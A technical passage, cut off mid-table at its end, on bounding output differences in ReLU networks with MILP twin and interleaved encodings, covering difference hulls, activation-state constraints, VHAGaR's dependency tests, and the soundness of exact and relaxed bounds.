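The output ReLU also needs a hull, which requires a range for Δv. Wang and colleagues use the ±0.3 from the layer-by-layer calculation. The hull then gives Δz ≤ (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275, which matches the ±0.275 they report and is 1.38 times the exact answer.

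The extra 0.05 in Δv comes from Δh₁. At the worst case, Δy₁ = 0.05 and Δy₂ = −0.15. The program sets Δh₂ = −0.15, which a real pair of runs can produce, but it also sets Δh₁ = 0.1, twice the neuron's input difference Δy₁. With Δh₁ = 0.05, the largest value a real pair of runs can produce for this Δy₁, Δv would be exactly 0.2.

Restoring the second copy's triangles helps in some cases but doesn't change the result here. For the inputs (0, 0) and (0.1, −0.1), the relaxed program can choose h₁ = h₂ = 0.3, ĥ₁ = 0.4, ĥ₂ = 0.15, z = 0.1 and ẑ = 0.375. Every value lies inside its triangle, and Δz is still 0.275. The triangles are 0.75 tall at zero, which is far too loose to rule out an error of 0.05.

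### Using the better range

The ±0.3 was already out of date when it entered the output neuron's hull, because the hidden hulls had just shown that Δv stays within ±0.25. With d = 0.25 instead, the bound becomes

Δz ≤ (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

The result improves from ±0.275 to ±0.25, which is 1.25 times the exact answer, without any new constraint or binary. Wang and colleagues' algorithm would do this with a window of 2, because it bounds Δv before it writes the output neuron's hull. The ±0.275 in their illustration is therefore slightly worse than their method can achieve. A window of 1 would not reach back from the output layer to the inputs, and the algorithm would stop at ±0.3.

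GROCET, the solver-free tool from Wang and colleagues, also reaches ±0.25. Substituting backwards from the output gives

Δz ≤ (Δv + 0.25)/2 ≤ 0.375Δx₁ − 0.125Δx₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0.25.

Repeating the same trick would gain nothing, because the range of Δv depends only on the hidden hulls, and the ±0.15 those hulls use is already exact.

### The printed figure for the relaxed basic encoding

The interleaved encoding looks best when compared with the LP relaxation of the basic twin encoding over the whole network at once. Wang and colleagues report a range of [−2.85, 1.5] for Δz under that relaxation and call it a 10.9-fold over-approximation. This range cannot be right, because they also report [0, 1.44] as the relaxed range of z in each copy, and two numbers in [0, 1.44] cannot differ by more than 1.44. Both ends of the reported range exceed this limit in magnitude. The range should also be symmetric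 around zero, because swapping the two copies negates any difference.

The error also affects the ratio, because the printed interval is 4.35 wide, the exact one is 0.4 wide, and 4.35/0.4 is 10.9. The short version that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 repeats both figures.

In the paper's calculation, y₁, y₂ and v all range over [−1.5, 1.5]. Each neuron's triangle relaxation therefore keeps its output between max(y, 0) and (y + 1.5)/2.

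Start with how large ẑ can be. Its first hidden neuron satisfies ĥ₁ ≤ (x̂₁ + 0.5x̂₂ + 1.5)/2. The second satisfies both ĥ₂ ≥ 0 and ĥ₂ ≥ ŷ₂, and therefore also ĥ₂ ≥ 0.25ŷ₂, which is a weighted average of the two. With that choice x̂₂ cancels:

v̂ = ĥ₁ − ĥ₂ ≤ 0.625x̂₁ + 0.75
ẑ ≤ (v̂ + 1.5)/2 ≤ 0.3125x̂₁ + 1.125

At x̂₁ = 1 this gives 1.4375, which matches the printed 1.44, so the paper and this calculation are using the same relaxation.

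Next, how small can z be in the first copy? Since h₁ ≥ y₁ and h₂ ≤ (y₂ + 1.5)/2,

z ≥ v ≥ y₁ − (y₂ + 1.5)/2 = 1.25x₁ − 0.75.

But z is also at least 0, so it is at least a quarter of that expression, 0.3125x₁ − 0.1875. Subtracting this from the limit on ẑ leaves

ẑ − z ≤ 0.3125(x̂₁ − x₁) + 1.3125 ≤ 0.03125 + 1.3125 = 1.34375.

The relaxed program attains this value. At input (0.6, 0.3), y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0, and the triangles allow h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, so z = 0. At input (0.7, 0.35), ŷ₁ = 0.875 and ŷ₂ = 0, and the triangles allow ĥ₁ = 1.1875, ĥ₂ = 0 and ẑ = 1.34375. The real network outputs 0.75 and 0.875 at these inputs, a difference of 0.125. The correct range is therefore ±1.34, which is 6.7 times the exact answer, not 10.9 times.

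With the corrected figures, the linear hull makes the relaxed bound about 4.9 times tighter than the basic encoding does (±0.275 against ±1.34), rather than about 7.9 times tighter as the printed figures imply. The correction also reverses the order of the two basic methods. Relaxing the whole network is slightly better than treating it exactly one layer at a time, but the printed figures make it look worse (10.9 against 7.5).

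A fair comparison should also let the basic encoding reuse its own improved range. The limit on v̂ above never exceeds 1.375. Using 1.375 instead of 1.5 in the output neuron's triangle, the same steps give ±1.29, which is about 5.1 times as wide as the interleaved encoding's ±0.25.

These factors are for δ = 0.1 and do not necessarily hold at other values. For small perturbations, the relaxed basic bound is 1.3125 + 0.3125δ, the interleaved bound is 2.5δ, and the exact answer is 2δ. The basic bound therefore stays above 1.3 even when the two inputs are identical. At δ = 0.01, the basic bound is about 66 times the exact answer, while the interleaved bound is still 1.25 times it. The fairly large δ in the illustration makes the basic encoding look better than it would at smaller δ.

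The table lists the results at δ = 0.1, from the unlinked copies down to the exact answer.

| Method | Range of Δz | Ratio to exact | Looseness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, layer by layer | ±1.5 | 7.5 | none (starting point) |
| Basic, relaxed as a whole, as printed | [−2.85, 1.5] | 10.9 | (figure is wrong) |
| Basic, relaxed as a whole, recomputed | ±1.34 | 6.7 | some pairs of hidden values that no single input produces |
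| The same, with the improved range for v | ±1.29 | 6.4 | spare height in the output neuron's triangle |
| Interleaved, layer by layer | ±0.3 | 1.5 | hidden values that drift apart between the copies |
| Interleaved with the hull, Δv range ±0.3 | ±0.275 | 1.38 | hidden differences that need contradictory input changes |
| Interleaved with the hull, Δv range ±0.25 | ±0.25 | 1.25 | spare height in the output neuron's hull |
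| Exact | ±0.2 | 1 | the hull's filling between the two triangles at the hidden neurons |

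## Constraints on shared activation states

The hull of the ReLU difference is loose mainly because it does not record whether a neuron is active in each copy. The program already stores this information for unstable neurons in each copy's binary variables, a and â. Constraints can use it by connecting a and â to the difference variables and to each other.

Verifiers without binaries, such as *ReluDiff* (2020), which compares two closely related networks, use similar cases in their proofs, but one bound has to cover every case. A MILP can keep the cases separate because its binaries select one for each pair of runs.

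### Four inequalities for the difference

Suppose that Δy always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Four inequalities then connect Δx to the activation states:

Δx ≤ u·â
Δx ≤ Δy − l(1 − â)
Δx ≥ l·a
Δx ≥ Δy − u(1 − a)

The two upper limits have the same form as the constraints x ≤ U·a and x ≤ y − L(1 − a) that Tjeng and colleagues use for a single ReLU, with differences in place of values. Swapping the two copies turns the upper limits into the lower ones. All four can be checked as Tjeng and colleagues check theirs, by trying both values of each binary variable. The check uses only the facts that Δx lies between 0 and Δy and that each output is at least 0 and at least its own input.

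- If â = 0, the second copy outputs 0, so Δx = −x ≤ 0, as Δx ≤ u·â requires. The other upper limit becomes Δx ≤ Δy − l, which holds because Δy − l is never negative.
- If â = 1, the second copy outputs ŷ. Since x ≥ y, it follows that Δx ≤ ŷ − y = Δy, which is the limit with l. The other becomes Δx ≤ u, which holds because Δx is never above both 0 and Δy.
- If a = 0, the first copy outputs 0, so Δx = x̂ ≥ 0, as Δx ≥ l·a requires. The other lower limit becomes Δx ≥ Δy − u, and Δy − u is never positive.
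- If a = 1, the first copy outputs y. Since x̂ ≥ ŷ, it follows that Δx ≥ ŷ − y = Δy, which is the limit with u. The other becomes Δx ≥ l, which holds because Δx is never below both 0 and Δy.

The table shows what the inequalities allow in each joint activation state. The last two columns show which states remain possible when the sign of the difference is known or when the copies agree.

| State (a, â) | Exact Δx | Left by the four inequalities | Remains if Δy ≥ 0 always | Remains if y = ŷ always |
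|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Δx = 0 | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | Δy | Δx = Δy | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | ŷ | 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | −y | Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0 | no | no |

When the two activation states agree, the inequalities fix Δx exactly. When they differ, the inequalities leave a triangle, and the constraints of the two copies narrow Δx down to ŷ or −y. When all binaries are integers, the inequalities therefore exclude no pair of runs that the two copies allow. They help only while some binaries are fractional, which is the case at almost every step of branch and bound.

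### Eliminating the binaries gives back the hull

Now let â take any value between 0 and 1. The limit Δx ≤ u·â requires â ≥ Δx/u, and the limit Δx ≤ Δy − l(1 − â) requires â ≤ (Δy − l − Δx)/(−l). A suitable â exists only if the lower requirement does not exceed the upper one:

Δx/u ≤ (Δy − l − Δx)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by −l·u, which is positive, and collecting the terms in Δx gives

Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

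This is the upper edge of the hull that Wang and colleagues use. The bounds 0 ≤ â ≤ 1 also give Δx ≤ u and Δx ≤ Δy − l, but the upper edge already implies both when Δy is in [l, u]. The same steps with a instead of â give the lower edge, Δx ≥ l(u − Δy)/(u − l). Taken alone, the four inequalities with relaxed binaries describe exactly the hull.

The constraints on Δx become tighter than the hull because a and â also appear in the ReLU constraints of the two copies, so the same fractional values must satisfy both sets of constraints. Suppose the earlier neuron with L = −2 and U = 3 has Δy in [−0.1, 0.1] and y = ŷ = 2. The true Δx is 0, and the hull allows anything between −0.05 and 0.05. The first copy's output is at least 2 and at most 3a, so a is at least 2/3, and the lower limit Δx ≥ Δy − 0.1(1 − a) gives Δx ≥ −0.033. All the constraints together narrow the range to about ±0.032. At y =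 ŷ = 3, both binaries must be 1, which forces Δx to its true value of 0.

The shared binaries restore some of the influence of y. The improvement is largest at the ends of the neuron's range and disappears around y = 0, where a relaxed binary can take any value.

### States differ only near zero

The region around zero is also the only place where the two states can differ. If one copy is active and the other is not, y and ŷ lie on opposite sides of zero, or one of them is zero, so |Δy| = |y| + |ŷ| and therefore |y| ≤ |Δy|. For the neuron above, with |Δy| at most 0.1, this region is 4% of its range.

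This makes the second binary much less important once the solver has fixed the first. If the solver sets a = 0, then y ≤ 0 and x = 0, so ŷ ≤ 0.1, and Δx ≤ u·â gives x̂ ≤ 0.1 for any value of â. In the basic twin encoding, the second copy's triangle still allows x̂ = 1.26 at ŷ = 0.1.

The two-neuron network worked by hand earlier shows the effect on a whole problem. Its exact answer is ±0.2, and the relaxed interleaved bound is ±0.25. Adding the four inequalities at every neuron does not improve the relaxed bound. For the inputs (−0.1, 0.2) and (0, 0.1), there are fractional binaries that satisfy every constraint and still give Δz = 0.25. The gain comes with the first branches. If the first hidden neuron has â = 1, then Δh₁ ≤ Δy₁. Together with the hull at the other hidden neuron, this gives

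Δv ≤ Δy₁ − (Δy₂ − 0.15)/2 = 1.25Δx₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

If it has â = 0, then Δh₁ ≤ 0 and Δv ≤ 0.15. At the output neuron, â = 1 gives Δz ≤ Δv and â = 0 gives Δz ≤ 0. In every case Δz ≤ 0.2, so branching on two of the six binaries gives the exact answer.

The basic encoding is still far from this after the same two branches. With â = 1 at both neurons, it allows the inputs (0.9, 0.4) and (1, 0.5) to have relaxed outputs of 0.375 and 1.25, a difference of 0.875.

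### When the difference has a known sign

The four inequalities need only the size of Δy. If its sign is also known, some joint states disappear altogether.

Suppose that Δy ≥ 0 for every allowed pair of inputs. The state (1, 0) requires ŷ ≤ 0 ≤ y, so it can occur only when y and ŷ are both zero. As Liao and colleagues note for a single ReLU, the encoding accepts either value of the binary at zero. The outputs are the same for both values, so always choosing 0 excludes no pair of runs. Every pair then satisfies a ≤ â, which leaves three joint states. If Δy ≤ 0 for every allowed pair, the constraint is a ≥ â. If the two copies always have the same activation state at the neuron, a = â, and one binary can serve both.

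The convention that each binary is 1 exactly when its ReLU's input is positive works for all neurons at once. A program can therefore include every ordering constraint of this kind that the verifier can prove.

An ordering constraint on the binaries barely tightens the relaxation without a matching constraint on the values. Suppose both copies of the earlier neuron with L = −2 and U = 3 receive the same input, y = ŷ = 0. Even with a = â, the relaxation still allows a = â = 0.4, x = 1.2 and x̂ = 0, a false difference of 1.2. Adding the constraint x = x̂ removes it. The value constraint therefore tightens the relaxed bound, and the binary constraint reduces the number of cases in the search.

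### How VHAGaR finds the orders

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR computes the minimal globally robust bound. It adds both kinds of constraint, which they call dependencies, before the main search starts. It first looks for an order between values and then converts it into an order between binaries. By their lemma, if x ≤ x̂ for every allowed pair of inputs, then a ≤ â. The same holds with the inequalities reversed, and if the outputs are always equal, so are the binaries. The proof uses the fact that ReLU is nondecreasing.

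The lemma concerns the outputs of the ReLUs, and an order between outputs is a weaker condition than an order between inputs. When both copies are inactive, both outputs are zero whichever input is larger.

Comparing every neuron of the first copy with every neuron of the second is impractical. For the largest network in the paper's evaluation, which has 2,077 neurons, it would require solving more than eight million optimisation problems, two for each pair. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare only corresponding neurons and pairs suggested by a shift of the image. They also try three faster tests before solving any optimisation problems.

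The test that needs the least computation applies to the first layers, where the perturbation alone may determine which copy of a neuron has the larger output. If this test is inconclusive for a neuron, the algorithm compares the output ranges of its two copies. The order is known when the lowest possible output of one copy is above the highest possible output of the other.

The third test propagates known orders through the weights. Δy is the sum of each weight times the corresponding Δx in the previous layer, so it is nonnegative if every product is. A positive weight preserves an order and a negative weight reverses it. If the products have mixed signs, the test gives no result, even when one product is much larger than the others.

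For the remaining neurons, the algorithm minimises and maximises the difference between the two outputs with small auxiliary programs. Each program contains both copies of the network up to that layer and the dependencies already found. Only the sign of each optimum matters, so the solver can stop before finding its exact value. A minimisation can stop once the solver proves either that the difference is never negative, which establishes the order, or that the minimum is negative, which refutes it. The maximisation can stop under the opposite conditions.

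The algorithm can also skip some of these programs. If a neuron's range in one copy extends beyond its range in the other copy on both sides, no order is possible, provided that the neuron reaches both ends of its wider range. If no neuron in a layer yields a dependency, the algorithm skips all deeper layers. An order could still reappear there, for example because two opposite differences cancel. Missing it only slows the search, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out, whereas adding a false order could make the answer wrong.

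The two-neuron network illustrates all of these tests. Suppose the perturbation adds the same amount t, between 0 and 0.1, to both inputs, as an increase in brightness would, and both images stay inside the square. In the first layer, Δy₁ = 1.5t and Δy₂ = 0.5t, so neither hidden neuron can decrease.

Propagation cannot order the output neuron, because that neuron subtracts one increasing value from another. Its input v has no fixed order, since moving from (−0.5, 0.5) to (−0.4, 0.6) lowers v from −0.75 to −0.8, but its output z is zero at both points. In the three regions where the network is linear, z changes by 1, 1.5 or 0 per unit of t, so z never falls. Minimising ẑ − z in an auxiliary program would give 0 and prove the order. All three neurons are then ordered, which leaves at most 3³ = 27 joint assignments instead of 4³ = 64.

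### One black pixel

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate their method with a small network that reads a 4×4 image. The first hidden layer has four convolutional neurons, each applying the same four weights to its own 2×2 block of pixels. The second hidden layer has two neurons, both connected to all four in the first. The perturbation sets the top-left pixel to 0 (black), the lowest possible value, and leaves the other 15 unchanged.

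Only one of the four convolutional neurons takes the black corner pixel as input. The other three receive the same values in both copies, so x = x̂ and a = â for them. The weight on the corner pixel is 1, so blackening it can only lower the remaining neuron's value or leave it unchanged, which gives x ≥ x̂ and a ≥ â.

Any difference between the two runs in the second layer must come from that one neuron. The layer's first neuron has a weight of 1 on it, so its value can only fall or stay the same, and a ≥ â again. The layer's second neuron has a weight of −1 on it, so its value can only rise or stay the same, and a ≤ â.

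Three of the six pairs are therefore equal and three are ordered. The basic encoding allows 4⁶ = 4,096 joint assignments. An equal pair has two possible joint states and an ordered pair has three, so at most 2³ × 3³ = 216 assignments remain. The number of binaries falls from 12 to 9. These reductions follow from the perturbation and the signs of the weights, so they require no auxiliary programs.

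Some of the 216 assignments still cannot occur. If the convolutional neuron that reads the black pixel is inactive in both copies, nothing downstream changes, so each of the two second-layer neurons must also have the same state in both copies. That leaves 2³ × 2² = 32 assignments for this case and 2³ × 2 × 3² = 144 for the neuron's other two states, or 176 in total. The constraints do not exclude the remaining 40 in advance, but the solver can discard each one when it reaches it, because the values in the two copies would contradict the binaries.

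When the black square covers a single pixel, the sign of a neuron's weight on that pixel determines which run gives the neuron the larger value. When the square covers nine pixels and a neuron has weights of both signs on them, the signs alone no longer determine the order. If each sign were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, only one neuron in 256 would have nine weights of the same sign. A convolutional layer retains far more of the equalities than of the orders, because most of its neurons take no input from the square and so have the same value in both runs. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron takes input from the square, so no equalities are guaranteed in this way.

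### Which perturbations give an order

VHAGaR supports seven kinds of perturbation. The table lists what each one implies about the input pixels and which constraints follow in the first hidden layer without solving an optimization program. For brightness and contrast, t is the amount by which the perturbation changes the image.

| Perturbation | Relation between the two images | Free constraints in the first hidden layer |
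|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: a square turns black | pixels inside fall or stay the same; pixels outside are equal | equality for neurons that do not read the square; an order if a neuron's weights on the square share a sign |
| Brightness: add t to every pixel | every pixel moves by the same amount | an order for every neuron, once the sign of t is fixed |
| Contrast: multiply every pixel by t | every pixel rises or stays the same if t ≥ 1, and falls or stays the same if t ≤ 1 | an order if all of a neuron's weights share a sign |
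| Translation: shift the image | each pixel equals one a fixed distance away; the uncovered edge turns black | equality between shifted neurons in a convolutional layer |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | pixels that come from outside the image turn black | almost none, since the other pixels are weighted averages |
| Patch: change pixels in a square freely, within a limit | pixels outside are equal | equality for neurons that do not read the square |
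| L∞: change every pixel by up to δ | none | none |

Brightness perturbations give the most constraints. In the first layer, Δy is t times the sum of the neuron's weights, so its sign depends only on t and that sum, whatever the signs of the individual weights. If t can be positive or negative, VHAGaR creates one program for each sign, which fixes the order of the two runs' values at every first-layer neuron. This split doubles the number of programs once, at the top of the search, and leaves at most three joint states per first-layer neuron in each program.

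The brightness rule depends on every pixel moving by exactly t, so it can fail when pixels are clipped. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen specify that perturbed pixels are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, but they omit the clipping from their formulas to keep the notation simple. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 on two pixels with values 1 and 0.5, and t = 0.1. Without clipping, Δy = 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1. With clipping, the first pixel stays at 1 and only the second rises, so Δy = −0.2. The sum-of-weights rule would then add a ≤ â and might remove a genuine pair of runs. The rule is safe if the program only allows pairs in which no pixel needs clipping. The constraints for contrast and occlusion do not have this problem, because clipping never reverses the order of two pixels.

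VHAGaR also splits contrast into two versions, with t below and above 1. This does not order the two copies of a neuron with mixed-sign weights, because Δy = (t − 1)(y − b), where b is the neuron's bias, and y − b can have either sign. If the bias is zero, then ŷ = t·y, so both copies always have the same state and a = â, even though the value can increase or decrease.

For translation, the useful pairs are neurons at different positions. All neurons in a convolutional channel use the same weights, so if the shift moves the image by one neuron's step, a neuron in the second copy computes the same value as its neighbour in the first. In a layer with a stride of three pixels, a one-pixel shift leaves no neuron in the second copy with a match in the first. A fully connected layer gives no equalities either, because its neurons have different weights.

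### Why an L∞ perturbation gives no order

For L∞ perturbations, VHAGaR lists no dependencies at the input, and no later computation can recover one, because the two inputs are symmetric. Swapping them gives another allowed pair and also swaps the two states of every neuron. If a ≤ â held for every pair, a ≥ â would too, so the neuron would always have the same state in both copies. Likewise, if x ≤ x̂ or x ≥ x̂ held for all pairs, the two values would always be equal.

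In the two-neuron network, moving from the input (−0.05, 0) to (0.05, 0) changes y₁ from −0.05 to 0.05, which activates the first hidden neuron. The reverse move deactivates it. Both moves are within δ = 0.1, so the states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both occur, and any ordering constraint at this neuron would remove genuine pairs.

VHAGaR's auxiliary programs can only refute an order in this setting. The symmetry usually limits the wasted computation to the first layer, since the algorithm stops when a layer yields no dependencies. However, if a layer has a neuron that is inactive for every input, that neuron's outputs in the two runs count as equal and the algorithm moves on to the next layer. This equality removes no binary variable, because the neuron was already stable.

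The question for classifiers is less symmetric, since only the first copy has to pick class c with high confidence, so an order might exist among the pairs that matter. But the auxiliary programs cannot find such an order because they contain the network only up to the layer in question and leave out the conditions on the scores. In their ablation, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure what the dependencies contribute for brightness, occlusion, patch and translation perturbations, but not for L∞ perturbations.

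For L∞, one can still create an order by splitting into cases, as VHAGaR does for brightness. Brightness needs only two cases because one number determines the change in the whole image. An L∞ perturbation has a separate sign for every pixel, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ sign patterns for a 28×28 image. Splitting on the sign of Δy at a single hidden neuron is more practical, and Fukuda and colleagues do this when they branch.

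The four inequalities hold regardless of the order and require only the bounds l and u, which for L∞ perturbations are narrow when δ is small and the weights are moderate. Constraints on the size of a difference also work when the two copies have different weights. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, ask whether leaving one data point out of the training set can change a classifier's answer for any input. They compare the network with a "hyper-network" that stands for many retrained versions at once. Their verifier bounds the difference between matching neurons, adds the bounds to the MILP as linear constraints, and replaces the exact ReLU encoding with a linear relaxation in hyper-network neurons where the difference is small. They describe the resulting error as small in practice, and the user can adjust it.

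## Which steps keep the answer exact

In the basic twin encoding, where binaries must be 0 or 1, each feasible point describes one real pair of runs, and every allowed pair appears as at least one feasible point. The objective depends only on the pair, so adding variables or adding or dropping constraints affects the answer only by changing which pairs are feasible. Such a step keeps the answer exact if it adds no impossible pair and keeps a real pair that attains the maximum. A step that only adds impossible pairs can raise the maximum but not lower it, so the result is still an upper bound on the true ε. A step that removes real pairs can push the maximum below the true ε, and a proof that relies on that maximum may be wrong.

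| Step | Effect on the pairs of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference variables and their equations | none | exact |
| Hull, four inequalities or ordering constraints added to exact ReLUs | none, if the constraints are valid | exact |
| Cutoff taken from a known pair | removes only worse pairs | exact |
| Hull or triangle in place of an exact ReLU | adds impossible pairs | upper limit |
| Window | adds impossible pairs | upper limit |
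| Early stop of the exact search | none | interval around the true value |
| Invalid constraint, or a bound that is too narrow | removes real pairs | possibly too low |

### Steps that keep every real pair

The difference variables and their equations leave the optimum unchanged, because they extend each feasible point in exactly one way.

Added inequalities keep the answer exact if each real pair still has at least one feasible point that satisfies all of them together. They cannot create feasible points, so they add no pairs, and this condition ensures that they remove none. The hull and the four inequalities for Δx hold at every feasible point where the binaries are whole numbers, so they cut off only fractional points.

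Ordering constraints such as a ≤ â can also cut off one of the two integer encodings of a run in which a ReLU's input is exactly zero. This is harmless as long as the other encoding remains feasible, which depends on how the verifier treats zero. Suppose x ≤ x̂ holds for every pair at some neuron, and one pair has y = 0 and ŷ = −1. Both outputs are zero, so this pair satisfies x ≤ x̂. Since ŷ = −1 forces â = 0, the constraint a ≤ â then requires a = 0. Tjeng and colleagues define a as 1 whenever the input is at least zero, and under that definition the pair would violate the constraint. However, their inequalities allow either value at zero, so the pair remains feasible in the actual program.

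An implementation could still make the encoding inexact. If the first copy's input has the range [0, 3], the neuron counts as always active, and a programmer might replace a with the constant 1. The constraint a ≤ â would then force â = 1, which is impossible at ŷ = −1.

A cutoff removes real pairs, but only ones that cannot be the best. Before its main search, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of confidences. The attack uses gradients to look for inputs that the network classifies confidently but that an allowed perturbation still pushes into the rival class. VHAGaR then adds the constraint γ ≥ γ₀, where γ₀ is the highest confidence the attack finds. A real pair attains γ₀, so the true maximum is at least γ₀ and the best pair stays in the program.

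VHAGaR also uses the attack to give the solver hints. If a binary variable has the same value in more than 95% of the successful attacks, VHAGaR suggests that value as a starting point. The solver can change it, so a bad hint can only slow the search.

If the attack has already found the best pair and rounding makes its computed confidence slightly too high, the cutoff may leave no feasible point. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set the bound to zero when their program is infeasible, since without a cutoff this means that no perturbation changes the class. With a cutoff, that zero could be wrong, so an implementation should lower γ₀ by a small margin or treat this kind of infeasibility separately.

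### Steps that add impossible pairs

Adding the hull to the exact ReLU constraints of both copies keeps the answer exact. If the hull replaces the second copy's ReLU constraints, the encoding also allows combinations that no pair of runs produces. The result is still sound because every real pair remains, but it is incomplete because the maximum may come from an impossible pair.

The proof for windows is by induction on the layers. The input ranges of x₀ and Δx₀ contain every allowed pair. Suppose the ranges for all layers before layer i are valid, and take any real pair of runs. Its values at the start of the window lie within the computed ranges. Its values inside the window satisfy the weighted sums, and they also satisfy the triangles and hulls because these are built from valid ranges. The pair is therefore a feasible point of the window's problem, so its y and Δy at layer i lie between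 the computed minimum and maximum. The same reasoning applies to x and Δx, so the ranges for layer i are valid.

This argument requires the hull to use the solver's proven upper bound on Δy, not the largest value found. If the solver stops early while maximising Δy, having found a pair with Δy = 0.28 and proved that no pair exceeds 0.31, the hull must use u = 0.31. With u = 0.28, the hull could exclude a pair that the solver had not found.

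The interleaved program is exact when it covers the whole network and has both binaries at every unstable neuron. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published with it loses this exactness by using windows and relaxed ReLUs, so the property may still hold when the algorithm returns a number larger than the allowed error.

An exact answer requires a window that reaches back to the input, as well as exact treatment of every ReLU. In the two-neuron network, treating each layer exactly but separately gives ±0.3, while the true range is ±0.2. When the window is as deep as the network and every neuron is refined, the last problem the algorithm solves is the exact program, and the algorithm returns ε itself. The window size and the number of refined neurons therefore control the trade-off between exactness and speed.

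### Missing and wrong dependencies

A missed dependency can only make the search slower. A valid ordering constraint already follows from the rest of the program, so leaving it out changes neither the set of real pairs nor the optimum. If the time limit expires before the search ends, the interval may be wider, but it still contains the true value.

A wrong dependency can change the answer. Suppose a faulty test adds the equality h₂ = ĥ₂ to the two-neuron network with δ = 0.1. Only the other hidden neuron can then change the output, so Δz is at most 0.15. The inputs (0.5, −0.5) and (0.6, −0.4) attain this value, because the second hidden neuron is inactive at both. The solver would report 0.15 as the exact answer and accept a requirement of ε = 0.18. But the real network's outputs at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by 0.2, which violates the requirement. The solver's result would not reveal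 the mistake, because 0.15 is the faulty program's true optimum and a real pair of inputs attains it.

### The interval from an unfinished search

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that VHAGaR returns an interval containing the minimal globally robust bound even when it runs out of time. Their proof relies on the program's maximum being the true maximum for each rival class t. This holds because the ReLU encoding is exact, as Tjeng and colleagues established, every dependency is valid, and the cutoff comes from a real pair.

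When the search stops, the true maximum lies between the best confidence found, γ_L, and the proved limit, γ_U. With several rivals, VHAGaR takes the largest of the lower values and the largest of the upper values. If the intervals for two rivals are [2.0, 2.5] and [1.0, 3.1], the combined interval is [2.0, 3.1]. The largest true maximum is at least 2.0, because the first rival reaches that value, and at most 3.1, because neither rival can exceed it.

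An unfinished search still proves that no input with confidence above γ_U changes class and that at least one input with confidence γ_L does. It leaves open whether any input with confidence between γ_L and γ_U changes class. Tjeng and colleagues describe the same effect for local checks, where a complete verifier with a time limit, like an incomplete one, settles only some of the questions.

The proof also includes a precision term. If 2.3 is the highest confidence from which an input can change class, the network is robust at every confidence above 2.3 but not at 2.3 itself. There is no smallest real number above 2.3, so the minimal bound does not exist. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore add η, the smallest step the computer can represent, and return the interval [γ_L + η, γ_U + η].

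This term is much smaller than the errors of a typical solver. Double-precision numbers near 2.3 are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, whereas solvers commonly accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶. The theorem assumes that the solver's bounds are correct, so it applies to the mathematical program and does not cover the last digits a solver prints.

The program also requires the rival's score to be strictly higher than every other score. MILP solvers handle only ≤, ≥ and =, so an implementation has to replace the strict inequality. Using ≥ is safe because it only adds ties, which can raise the maximum but not lower it. Requiring a small positive margin instead could exclude a real change of class in which the rival leads by less than the margin.

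### Binaries that are almost whole numbers

Solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept binary values within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁵, a typical setting, and a neuron has L = −100 and U = 100. If its input is −1, its output x should be 0. But if a = 0.00001, which the solver treats as 0, the constraint x ≤ U·a allows x = 0.001. This error equals the input perturbation δ = 0.001 that Wang and colleagues used in their fuel consumption experiments.

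The error can produce a false difference between two identical runs. For example, both copies may receive the input −1, but the first outputs 0 and the second 0.001. Later weights can enlarge this difference, and a solver that maximises the output difference will tend to choose such values wherever they increase it.

This problem is smaller in local checks. When the input region is a small ball, the input of an unstable neuron covers only a narrow range that includes zero, so L and U are both small and the false output shrinks with the ball. In a global program, L and U come from the whole domain, but the measured difference is roughly proportional to δ, so the false output can become larger relative to that difference as δ shrinks.

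Difference constraints reduce this exposure. If Δy lies within ±0.1 at the same neuron, the inequality Δx ≤ u·â with â = 0.00001 limits the false difference to 0.000001, a thousand times less than before. Both copies may still output 0.001 where they should output 0, but their outputs must be almost equal. Some error remains because the solver's tolerance for small violations of the constraints themselves does not shrink with u.

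Accepting near-integer values for the binary variables enlarges the feasible set, so it usually raises the reported maximum, which is safe for a proof. The input pair the solver returns may not reach that maximum, but running the real network on both inputs gives their true difference, which is a valid lower bound. Rounding errors in the relaxed bounds are more dangerous, because if the solver computes a subproblem's bound slightly too low, it may discard the subproblem that contains the worst pair.

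Errors can also enter before the main search, because L, U, l and u often come from solver runs. Widening each interval by a small margin protects against this and loosens the intervals only slightly. A margin does not work for the orders that VHAGaR derives from auxiliary programs. If both copies of a neuron can be inactive at once, the smallest possible x̂ − x is at most zero, so a valid order x ≤ x̂ has a minimum of exactly zero. Requiring a clearly positive minimum would reject almost every useful order, and accepting zero leaves no margin for rounding errors. Orders that follow from the signs of the weights avoid this problem because they need no solver.

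### Proofs that can be checked in fractions

One can also use a solver that may make errors and check its proof afterwards. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how to do this with exact fractions. Floating-point weights are themselves fractions, so the real-number network can be described exactly this way.

The method relies on valid inequalities remaining valid when they are multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added together. Suppose the constraints are Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. Nonnegative multipliers λ with λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ prove that cᵀv ≤ τ, and Gokavarapu calls them an entailment certificate. If instead λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, the sum states that zero is at most a negative number, so no point satisfies the constraints. Gokavarapu calls these multipliers a Farkas certificate. Whenever a linear inequality holds throughout a nonempty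 relaxation, it has an entailment certificate with rational multipliers.

The relaxed interleaved bound for the two-neuron network shows how this works. It uses five inequalities:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
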